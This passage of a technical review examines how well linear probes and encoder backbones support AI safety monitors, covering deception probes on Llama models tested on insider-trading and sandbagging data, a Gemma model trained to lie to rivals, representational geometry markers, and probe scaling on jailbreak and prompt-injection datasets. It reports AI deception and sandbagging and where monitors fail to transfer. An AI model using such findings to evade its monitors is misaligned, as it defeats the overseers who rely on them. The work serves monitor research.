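Spectral concentration measures whether the factors lie along the leading components. Kutluozen and colleagues keep the first r components, rescale each to a variance of 1 and compute reverse R² on them, which gives the average share of each component's variance that the factors explain. For their last measure, the cross-style test, they train a probe on images in one visual style and apply it to images of the same kinds of scene in another. If a representation scores close to 1 on every measure, they call it a linear world model of the factors.

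The first test of the measures used a simulation with two known factors. A fixed set of 256 random cosines converted the factors into the input to a small network with 1,024 output features. One version of the network kept its random weights. Two others were trained to predict the factors, one of them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The probes were trained on points near the centre of the factors' range and tested on points further out, instead of on a second style.

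| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² on outer points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Random weights | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.892 |

Forward R² can't distinguish the three networks. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay raised reverse R² because reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so penalising these weights pushes the factors into directions with more variance. The two trained networks transferred equally well to the outer points despite their difference in reverse R². The simulation therefore supports the claim that decodability and share of variance are separate properties, but not the claim that a larger share improves transfer.

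### What the measures show about DINOv3

To test real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld. Each scene contains four people and two animals, whose positions give 12 factors. The base-size DINOv3, one of the image encoders that detect generated images well, had a forward R² of 0.88 and a reverse R² of 0.18, compared with 0.33 and 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights.

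The first of those two random-weight figures is misleadingly low because all the probes used the same penalty on large weights. This penalty lowers the random network's score more because its features vary less. With a penalty tuned for each network, the random network's forward R² doubled to 0.66, while DINOv3's rose only to 0.91. The table gives results with the tuned penalties, averaged over the two styles. The last column is the correlation between a probe's predictions and the true positions in the style it wasn't trained on.

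| Representation | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Cross-style correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| DINOv3 base, random weights | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Raw pixels (32 × 32) | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 | not tested |

The positions can be read more accurately from larger DINOv3 models, but they account for a smaller share of the variance. One would expect this if larger models represent more things besides the positions. Kutluozen and colleagues note that there is good reason for a general-purpose encoder to do so. The smaller share did no visible harm, since the cross-style correlation was about the same for all three model sizes.

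A probe on a shrunken image, with no network, predicted the positions more accurately than a probe on any DINOv3 model. The raw pixels also matched DINOv3 on reverse R², so neither high probe accuracy nor a high reverse R² proves that an encoder has learned anything. High spectral concentration doesn't prove it either. The base DINOv3 scored 0.26 and its random counterpart 0.03, but an untrained ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, reached 0.35.

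The cross-style test most resembles a monitor's task, and even DINOv3 did badly on it. Its probe was at first useless in the other style, with an R² of −58.8, because the predictions were on the wrong scale. Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled the predictions using half of the labelled images in the new style. This raised R² to 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other, compared with about 0.9 within a style. Positions were easy to read in both styles, but the weights that worked in one mostly didn't work in the other. A monitor in this situation would need new labels even to set its threshold.

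Kutluozen and colleagues interpret the result more favourably. In a version of the test that averaged over image patches, DINOv3's correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the new style, while the random network's fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The gap between them stayed about the same, which they regard as their strongest evidence that DINOv3 has learned position independently of style. They may be right about what DINOv3 learned in pretraining, but a developer's monitor would still track position less well in the new style.

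### How far the measures apply

Kutluozen and colleagues note that a low score rules out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but not other kinds of structure. An encoder also scores low if it represents a factor faithfully along a curve or stores it in a direction with little variance.

The results also depend on the images and on how researchers code the factors. On dSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a plain background, the random DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the pretrained one 0.09. A random network's features stay close to its input, and in such simple images the factors determine most of the pixels. In two of six comparisons on collections of this kind, coding the factors as numbers in a different way reversed which network scored higher. On photographs of celebrities, with 40 attributes such as hair colour as factors, the pretrained encoders reached 28% to 36%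 of the ceiling and the random ones 7% to 11%.

None of these factors resembles what a safety monitor is meant to detect. The trace an image generator leaves in its images is faint, so it will account for little of the variance in almost any encoder's representations, even one that detects it well. A low reverse R² for such a trace would therefore not be a reason to reject a backbone.

A concept's small share of the variance can still cause errors indirectly, by affecting which weights a head learns. Suppose the concept and a nuisance feature both separate the training classes perfectly. The concept coordinate is +1 or −1, and the nuisance coordinate is +3 or −3. Any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 give scores of exactly +1 and −1. Training with the usual penalty on squared weights leads to the smallest such weights, which are w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The nuisance then supplies 90% of the score,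 only because it varies more. If it reverses in new data, a positive example scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the monitor gets every example wrong. The concept coordinate alone would still classify every example correctly, unlike in the invented backbone B, where that coordinate was weak.

### Choosing better directions in a fixed model

The strongest evidence that this happens in practice comes from probes for deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) kept the backbone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fixed and changed only the directions that the head could use. The probes used layer 15 activations, averaged over the tokens of each response. They were trained on responses to role-play scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie. After ambiguous cases were removed, 231 responses remained, 172 of them deceptive. With so few examples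 and thousands of dimensions, many different directions separate the classes.

They tested the probes on three other datasets. In one, the model plays a trader who has used inside information and must report on the trade. In another, it deliberately does badly on some tasks, which is known as sandbagging. On the third, in which the trader has to confirm an earlier lie, the ordinary probe already had an AUROC of 0.874, so there was little left to gain. These are the AUROCs for the other two:

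| Training data and directions | Insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, full representation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target data, first 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars computed the principal components of the role-play activations and kept the first 100. A probe trained on the target data using only these components did well on both datasets (last row), so the components contain the information a probe needs. The ordinary probe fails because it learns the wrong direction.

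To find better directions, they used a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step. They divided the target dataset into five parts and set one aside. For each of the 100 candidate components, they trained a one-component probe on the role-play data and tested it on the other four parts of the target data. They kept the component whose probe had the highest AUROC. Next, they tried adding each remaining component, training and testing the same way, and kept the best addition. They repeated this step until no addition raised the AUROC by more than 0.001, then tested the final probe on the part they had set aside. They repeated the whole procedure with each of the other parts set aside in turn. The search stopped after an average of 15 components for insider trading and 14 for sandbagging.

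The target labels determine which components the probe may use, but not their weights. A developer facing unfamiliar deception can't choose components this way, because doing so requires labelled examples of that deception. Yoo and Skapars therefore call 0.929 an upper bound on transfer, not an estimate of what a monitor would achieve. It isn't a strict mathematical limit, because the search never removes a component it has added and so can miss a better combination.

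### Why ordinary training picks other components

The search selected different components from the ones an ordinary probe uses. Nine of the ten components with the most influence on the role-play probe are among the 12 with the highest variance, compared with only two of the 13 that the search selected for insider trading on the full dataset. This fits the calculation with the penalty on squared weights, although Yoo and Skapars didn't test that explanation. Another possible explanation is that high-variance components contain more of the wording and topics peculiar to the role-play data.

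Simpler ways of choosing components didn't work. A probe restricted to the components with the most variance did much worse than the greedy probe on both datasets. Using only the components that the role-play probe weighted most gave about the same result as using the full representation.

Yoo and Skapars also ranked the components by their weight in a probe trained on the target data, then trained a new probe on the role-play data using only the top-ranked ones. This helped on insider trading, but on sandbagging the new probe did worse than chance. This is probably because some components separate honest from deceptive answers in both datasets but with opposite signs, so the weights learned from the role-play data have the wrong sign for the target data.

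### Choosing directions without target data

To use this finding, a developer needs a way to choose components in advance. Yoo and Skapars used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to choose them. For each of the 100 components, they gave the model the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6. The 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs made up the new representation.

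The resulting probe achieved 78% of the greedy search's improvement on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. The ratings are plausible but imperfect. One component that the search had chosen for both datasets contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, and it was rated 6. Another that the search had chosen for both contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of projects, but it was rated 3 because it was judged a peculiarity of the role-play data. The evidence is also limited to one model, one layer and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars compared the 19 components with the 19 of highest variance and with the 81 left over, but not with random sets of 19.

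Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose directions in activation space without using any deception dataset. They had a model answer the same questions as each of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character, computed the principal components of these averages and trained probes on only the first three components. On two small Llama models, these probes transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes trained on the full activations, though some did worse on the kind of data they were trained on.

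A larger test shows that such a direction can measure something other than deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the characters' honest–deceptive direction for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and applied it to a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. At the benchmark's usual layer, the direction had an AUROC of 0.148, meaning it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The deceptive characters had lied by withholding or twisting information, not by claiming ignorance.

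Al Zami and colleagues then added characters who feign ignorance. On three of four models, the new direction at the middle layer transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset, but it failed on Qwen. Part of its success on the denial dataset came from the wording of the lies. Nearly all of them are claims that the model doesn't know, so checking for such a phrase gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. On Llama and Qwen, the direction did no better than random directions at separating lies from honest denials in the same words. A probe trained on more varied data also worked about as well as the new direction. On the Llama model, a probe trained on every dataset except the denial one had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.917 for the direction.

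### When the labels don't identify the concept

Sometimes no choice of components or penalty can help, because the training labels fit two concepts equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which the model should tell to an ally and reverse for a rival. If a developer trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the label is the secret value, which is also the answer the model should give. With a rival, the two are opposites, so if the probe has learned to read the answer, its AUROC for the truth is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the answer.

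Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model by reward until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies identified the truth in conversations with rivals with an AUROC of only 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations. The truth could still be read from the activations, but someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had learned to hide it.

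The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second probe was trained on twice as many examples, including labelled lies. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may read a stored copy of it rather than anything the model worked out. Another test avoids the difference in labels by training two probes for Llama-3.1-8B on conversations with allies only, under different system prompts. Both classified new ally conversations perfectly, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986, a difference a developer could not have found by testing on ally data.

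This sensitivity also appears outside the game. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) examined about 2,000 probes trained with different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. Jayabahu reports that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to please the user. A single probe trained on every type of lie in the study did well on all of them. The model therefore has directions that work for all these types, but this doesn't show that they would work for a type missing from the training data.

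### What this means for comparing backbones

Yoo and Skapars' figures give a rough estimate of how much of a failure comes from the head's direction. On insider trading, choosing components greedily reduced the ordinary probe's error from 0.294 to 0.071, or by 76%. On sandbagging, the error fell from 0.394 to 0.168, or by 57%. The backbone, the layer and the data that determined the weights were the same for both probes. A developer who saw only the ordinary probe's errors might have blamed the backbone and replaced it unnecessarily.

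Image classifiers can fail in the same way. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* used pictures of birds in which water birds nearly always appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. A network was 74.9% accurate on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Retraining only its last layer, on images with balanced backgrounds, raised this to 92.9%. But *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found with medical images that the retrained layer did better on the hardest groups but could still rely on nuisance features.

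In other cases the head accounts for much less of the lost performance. In Elabid and Arar's speech monitor, for example, a new head recovered only about a quarter of it. To tell which case applies, a developer can train a new head on labelled examples of the new data. If the new head also fails, the layer probably lacks a usable signal. If it succeeds, the layer contains the information, though the new head may rely on nuisance features of the new data.

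The large speech comparisons didn't include this check. Their heads were all trained in the ordinary way on the same examples, so they could all have learned similarly poor directions. The small differences between heads show that the usual designs are nearly interchangeable on average, but a better direction may still have been available. A backbone may also have ranked first because ordinary training finds the useful direction more easily in it. Better training data or a better choice of directions could reduce that advantage.

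## Whether the geometry of a representation predicts transfer

Training a new head on unfamiliar data shows whether a backbone can support a monitor there, but this requires labelled examples, and developers usually have to choose a backbone before they have any. Some researchers therefore look for warning signs in the representation of familiar data. They measure how widely the examples of a class spread, in how many directions, and which examples lie close together. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) calls such measurements markers and compares them to cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease before they understood the mechanism.

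### How to measure the shape of a class

An image classifier turns each picture of a dog into a vector, and the vectors from many such pictures form a cloud that researchers call a class manifold. Chou and colleagues take the vectors from the last layer before the classifier's output.

The participation ratio estimates how many directions the cloud spreads over. If λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal component of the cloud, the ratio is

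D_PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i².

A cloud with equal variance in ten directions has a ratio of 10. If one direction has a variance of 91 and the other nine have 1 each, the ratio is 100²/8,290, or about 1.2, because nearly all the spread is in one direction.

The participation ratio doesn't depend on the other classes, so it also counts spread that doesn't affect telling dogs from cats. Chou and colleagues prefer three measures that take the task into account, all derived from projecting the vectors onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions. The critical number of neurons, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear classifier can still separate the classes at least half the time. Compact classes that lie far apart remain separable in very few dimensions.

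Some points of a class constrain the classifier more than others, and each random projection picks out its own set of these anchor points. Their average is the centre of the class, and their deviations from the centre describe the spread that matters for the task. The effective dimension, D_eff, is roughly the number of directions these deviations cover. The effective radius, R_eff, is roughly their size relative to the centre's distance from the origin. The effective utility, Ψ_eff, lies between 0 and 1 and is roughly the share of N_crit that comes from variation within the classes. With P classes,

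N_crit = P × D_eff / [Ψ_eff × (1 + 1/R_eff²)].

Classes are therefore easier to separate if they vary in fewer directions, have a smaller radius or have a higher utility. For two classes with an effective dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, N_crit is 20/1.8, or about 11. Halving only the radius lowers it to 20/4.5, or about 4.

If every class shrinks to a single point, no variation remains within the classes and utility falls to zero, although the classifier still needs some dimensions to tell the points apart. Low utility therefore suggests that the network has removed more variation than it needed to.

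### Why compact classes can transfer badly

Compact classes seem better under the formula, but a network that makes its training classes compact may remove exactly the variation that distinguishes new classes. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that the classes in the training data become easier to separate as a network learns features for its task. However, a network trained to tell dogs from cars can give every dog nearly the same vector without losing accuracy. A probe would then have almost no information for telling terriers from poodles.

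Monitors often have to detect differences between examples of the same kind of content, such as a photographed dog and a generated one. A backbone that compresses each kind of content too tightly could discard the traces that show an image was generated.

More variation isn't always better, however. Untrained networks have a very high effective dimension and generalise badly, so Chou and colleagues compare only networks that already do well on the original task. They suggest that those with low dimension and utility rely on a few specialised features, possibly including shortcuts such as recognising cows by the surrounding grass. This is an interpretation, since they didn't check which features the networks used.

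### Networks with similar accuracy

Chou and colleagues first looked for useful markers in small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. For each architecture and training algorithm, they combined four learning rates with four weight decay strengths and repeated each combination with three random seeds. Every network reached at least 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on CIFAR-100, which has 100 other categories.

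Some networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed greatly on CIFAR-100. Test accuracy and simple statistics, such as the share of inactive units, predicted these differences weakly and inconsistently. Effective dimension and utility predicted them well in every architecture, and higher values went with better transfer. The result also held for larger networks, a second training algorithm and probes trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset. The ordinary participation ratio was also a strong predictor, so a developer may not need the more elaborate measures.

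The experiments don't show that a higher dimension causes better transfer, because learning rate and weight decay could affect both. A better test would be to train networks to keep a higher dimension while holding everything else constant, which Chou and colleagues leave to future work.

Another test used CIFAR-10 images with added noise, fog, changed brightness and other distortions. The categories stayed the same, so each network kept its original classifier and no probe was trained. In this test, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor of transfer, though not always a reliable one, and the link between compression and poor transfer didn't hold.

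The test on distorted images is closer to what a monitor usually faces, where the head is already trained and the inputs change but the classes don't. In the CIFAR-100 test, by contrast, the probes learned from labelled examples of the new data. Effective dimension and utility may therefore predict how well a retrained head will do, but not whether an existing head will keep working. Neither test included a nuisance feature like the silence in the speech data.

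### Choosing between two sets of published weights

The second part of the study used 20 architectures from the PyTorch software library. Each comes with an older and a newer set of weights, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues measured effective dimension and utility on ImageNet images and preferred the weights that were clearly higher on both. They made no prediction if the measures disagreed or the differences were within the margin of error. They then trained linear probes on nine other datasets, including pets, flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

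RegNet X 16GF is a typical case. The newer weights raised its ImageNet accuracy from 80.1% to 82.7% but lowered its effective dimension from 10.5 to 8.8 and its utility from 0.929 to 0.899. If the radius was 1 for both sets of weights, N_crit for two classes fell from 11.3 to 9.8, so the ImageNet classes became easier to separate. Yet the probe's accuracy on aircraft fell from 41.8% to 28.0%, and the older weights did better on six of the nine datasets.

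Overall, the markers picked the better weights in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues contrast this with 37% for ImageNet accuracy, but the two percentages don't seem to cover the same comparisons. The markers made predictions for only 14 architectures, which gives 126 comparisons, whereas 37.22% is exactly 67 of 180, the number for all 20 architectures. The published results allow a recount on the same 126:

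| Architectures | Comparisons | Markers right | ImageNet accuracy right | Older weights better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 convolutional networks | 99 | 80 (81%) | 26 (26%) | 73 (74%) |
| 3 vision transformers | 27 | 12 (44%) | 14 (52%) | 12 (44%) |
| All 14 | 126 | 92 (73%) | 40 (32%) | 85 (67%) |

One of the transformer comparisons was a tie. When the two are compared on equal terms, the markers' advantage over ImageNet accuracy is larger than the paper reports. But a developer could have done almost as well without measuring anything, by always choosing the older weights (last column). The markers favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures. Their whole advantage over this rule comes from the exception, WideResNet, where they favoured the newer weights and were right on eight of nine datasets.

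The 126 comparisons also rest on only 14 predictions, one for each architecture, and eight of those architectures are RegNets. The result may largely reflect a single change in training practice that both compressed the classes and made transfer worse. The six architectures for which the markers gave no prediction provide some evidence in their favour. If the 37% does cover all 180 comparisons, ImageNet accuracy predicted correctly in exactly half of the comparisons involving these six (27 of 54). The markers would then have given no prediction where neither set of weights was consistently better.

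Vision transformers matter most for monitors because most current image encoders are vision transformers. The markers were right for them less than half the time, and for the largest, ViT-H/14, on only one of nine datasets. Judging by their names, the two sets of transformer weights also differ in how they were trained, since the older set combines a pretrained backbone with a linear classifier, while the newer set comes from fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet. In ViT-L/16, the newer weights had a lower effective dimension than the older ones (6.5 versus 9.6) but higher probe accuracy on aircraft (55.8% versus 45.5%). Three architectures are too few to prove that the markers fail for transformers, but these results give developers little reason to rely on the markers for those models.

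### Neural collapse and numerical rank

Two other markers also measure compression. Neural collapse is the tendency of a network, late in training, to give all examples of a class nearly the same vector. Chou and colleagues measure it as

NC1 = (1/P) × tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B† is a pseudo-inverse of the covariance between class averages, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. A small NC1 means that examples vary little within their class compared with the differences between classes.

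Numerical rank counts the directions in which a class's variance is at least a thousandth of its largest variance. It counts all these directions equally, whereas the participation ratio gives more weight to directions with larger variance. In the earlier example, with one variance of 91 and nine of 1, the participation ratio is 1.2 but the numerical rank is 10. Researchers had previously used rank mainly to compare layers of one network, where layers with lower rank tend to have lower probe accuracy on new classes.

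In the CIFAR-10 experiments, neural collapse predicted transfer less consistently than effective dimension and utility did. Numerical rank predicted it well in most settings. With the PyTorch weights, the differences nearly disappeared. Predictions from all the markers and pairs of markers that Chou and colleagues tried were right in 62% to 76% of cases, and some were right slightly more often than those from effective dimension and utility. These percentages are hard to compare because the predictions for each marker cover a different set of architectures. A developer who always chose the older weights would do about as well as the bottom of that range, since those weights were better in at most 112 of the 180 comparisons, or 62%.

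### Whether the diagnosis or the hospital determines the neighbours

None of these markers distinguishes useful variation from nuisance variation. Researchers in pathology, the study of diseased tissue, have a more direct test. Their encoders turn small patches of microscope images into vectors, and a head predicts a diagnosis from them. Hospitals use different stains and scanners, so the images also contain traces of the hospital they came from. If one hospital supplies most of the cancer cases, a head can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the cancer.

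de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a robustness index to measure this risk. They found the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch and calculated

R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same hospital),

with both counts added up over all patches. An index above 1 means that cancer type determines which patches are close together more than the hospital does. They tested ten encoders on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five hospitals, and only one, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2.

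Linear classifiers identified the cancer type about equally well with two of the encoders, Phikon (82.9% accuracy) and Phikon-v2 (83.0%), but the encoders' robustness indices were 0.84 and 0.74, respectively. De Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a classifier that assigns each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When it misclassified a patch using Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours of the wrong type came from the patch's own hospital more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

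The index is hard to compare across datasets because it depends on the number of classes and hospitals. With two equally common diagnoses and 30 equally large hospitals, even random neighbours would give an index of about 15. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a later version that ranges from 0 to 1 and is part of PathoROB, a benchmark covering 28 tissue classes and 34 hospitals. This version counts only helpful neighbours, which share the diagnosis but come from another hospital, and misleading ones, which come from the same hospital but have another diagnosis. The index is the fraction of these neighbours that are helpful.

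Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that this version can leave out most of the data. On Camelyon, a collection of normal and cancerous tissue, between 54% and 90% of patches had neither kind among their 11 nearest neighbours, depending on the encoder. They replaced the index with a margin for each patch,

margin = (d_misleading − d_helpful) / (d_misleading + d_helpful),

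where each d is the average distance to the five nearest neighbours of that kind. A negative margin means that the misleading neighbours are closer. Four of their 20 encoders recognised cancer on Camelyon about equally well but had very different margins. The accuracies come from classifiers that use the nearest neighbours:

| Encoder | Accuracy on cancer | Accuracy on hospital | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
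|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| CONCHv1.5 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 0.19 | 17.4% |
| Hibou-B | 97.3% | 99.9% | −0.09 | 73.7% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |

Grisi and colleagues tested whether the margin predicts failures by training linear probes on increasingly biased data, until the hospital fully predicted the diagnosis. They measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each probe lost. Probes on encoders with higher margins lost less, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.93 on three datasets. The correlations were between 0.64 and 0.85 on hospitals outside the training data. This is stronger evidence for a monitor developer than the ImageNet result, because the classes stay the same and a known nuisance causes the failure. It also fits the calculation in which a head relied mostly on the nuisance feature because that feature varied more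 than the concept.

The accuracy with which a classifier can identify the hospital is a simpler measurement than the margin, and it ranks the encoders almost as well. On Camelyon, its rank correlation with the median margin was −0.94. The 0-to-1 index also predicted the probes' losses about as well as the margin did. The margin's main advantage is that it identifies the vulnerable patches, which every encoder had.

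All these methods require labels for the nuisance. Speech datasets often record the codec or the source collection, and image datasets often record the file format, so developers could calculate similar margins for detectors of fakes. But they can't do this for a nuisance that nobody has noticed. Reverse R² and spectral concentration have a similar limitation.

### Whether better models will make the choice unimportant

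Measuring the geometry of each backbone would be less useful if all good backbones were becoming alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that models are converging on one statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models in pairs, measuring what share of each image's nearest neighbours the two models had in common. Models that did well on more tasks had more neighbours in common. They also compared the neighbours of captions in language models with those of the matching images in vision models, and found more overlap for language models that were better at predicting text.

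One argument for convergence is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Another is that larger models can represent more functions, which makes two of them more likely to find the same best solution. If models keep converging, strong pretrained models should eventually support equally good monitors, and developers could choose the cheapest.

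The convergence may partly be an artefact of how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out two reasons larger models can appear more similar than they are. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one model with how similar it is in the other. Its chance level rises with the number of dimensions, so wide models score higher even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so their best match is likely to be higher by chance.

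To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that images no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the best match each time. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, counted real scores below it as zero and rescaled the rest. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, but left the correlation for shared neighbours near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

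*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so whether the overall geometry converges remains an open question. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that models share far fewer neighbours when the test set is larger, and inferred that they share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to the measure. In a larger set, the same number of nearest neighbours covers a shorter distance, so agreement requires a finer match.

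Some similarity between models may not come from training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that untrained models were even more alike than trained ones, so the shared transformer design accounts for a substantial part of the similarity. The similarity between trained models was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model determines its answer.

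The similarity between two models' representations also depends on the models' training tasks and on the images used to measure it. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of models did well despite having dissimilar representations. The training task influenced how well similarities carried over from one dataset to another, while architecture and model size mattered less.

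Pathology encoders have not converged much either, and a shared training method doesn't guarantee similarity. In *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Mishra and Lotter (2025) correlated the distances between image patches in six encoders. The highest correlation was 0.555, between UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath, which share a training method. But UNI2 was the encoder least similar to Virchow2, which uses that method too. In all six, patches from the same slide were much closer together than patches from different slides, while disease had little effect on the distances.

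Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for partial convergence. They describe a representation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input, plus noise. The attributes are the same for every model, but the directions and weights depend on training. Inputs that share many attributes are close together in every good model, even if the distances differ between models. A trace of generation could be an attribute that has a large weight in one model and almost none in another. Bangachev and colleagues found that representations of rare words align less across models than those of common words. If this extends to other data, alignment may be weakest on the unusual inputs that monitors have to catch.

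Two backbones can agree almost perfectly on which images are neighbours and still differ in how well they support a monitor. Suppose two encoders represent the content of images identically, in 100 directions with a variance of 1 each. The first encoder also has a coordinate for traces of generation, with a mean of +0.5 for fakes and −0.5 for real images and a standard deviation of 0.1. Content contributes 200 on average to the squared distance between two images, and the extra coordinate adds only about 1 when one image is fake and the other real. Most images therefore have nearly the same neighbours in both encoders. Yet a linear head on the first encoder can detect almost every fake, while no head on the second can beat chance if the content is the same in real and fake images.

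## How model size and family affect probes on language models

Companies often release a language model in several sizes with much the same design, so researchers can see how a probe changes as its backbone grows. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, using 32 to one million labelled examples. The developer of a monitor can seldom choose the backbone freely, because the probe has to read the model that users are talking to. But a forecast of the probe's error would help the developer decide how many examples to label and whether a probe on that model can be good enough.

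Wu and Wei compared two kinds of linear probe. The last-token probe reads one layer at the final token of the prompt. The all-layer probe, a design from a jailbreak defence called Constitutional Classifiers++, reads every layer at every token, smooths the token scores and takes the highest. For a model with 7 billion weights (7B), the all-layer probe has 100,352 weights and the last-token probe has 3,584.

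### Why public datasets hide differences between models

A dataset can reveal differences between backbones only if some of them do badly on it. Wu and Wei analysed 14 public safety datasets in detail, and on seven of them a probe on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of at least 0.90 after training on 32 examples. A classifier that only counted words and pairs of neighbouring words had AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00 on the 14 datasets, so vocabulary alone predicts much of the label. Even a small model represents which words a prompt contains, so a larger one has little room to do better.

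They therefore built six harder datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. In one pair, the true statement says that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one says that he served in the United States Marine Corps. Each false answer is the true answer for someone else, so a probe can't rely on the words "Marine Corps" as a sign of falsehood.

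The table lists what differs within each pair and how many labelled examples the all-layer probe needed on three Qwen2.5 models to reach a probe error (1 minus AUROC) of 0.10. A dash means the probe didn't reach that error with a million examples.

| Dataset | What differs within a pair | 3B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The answer in a factual statement | – | – | 2,900 |
| Sycophancy | The claim a user makes, with which the assistant agrees | 2,800 | 3,000 | 780 |
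| Policy violation | The policy clause shown with the same content | 410,000 | 220,000 | 88,000 |
| General harm | The words that make a request harmful | 1,400 | 920 | 120 |
| Jailbreak | The same, inside text that urges the model to comply | – | – | 20,000 |
| Prompt injection | The same, inside data that an AI agent reads | 15,000 | 8,200 | 1,300 |

The last three datasets use largely the same requests. On the 72B model, the probe needed 120 examples for plain requests and 20,000 for requests inside jailbreak text, although the surrounding text does not affect the label. About a fifth of the jailbreak examples are harder still because they also disguise the request with a simple code. Harmless requests appear in the same surrounding text as harmful ones, so these probes detect harmful requests rather than jailbreak attempts.

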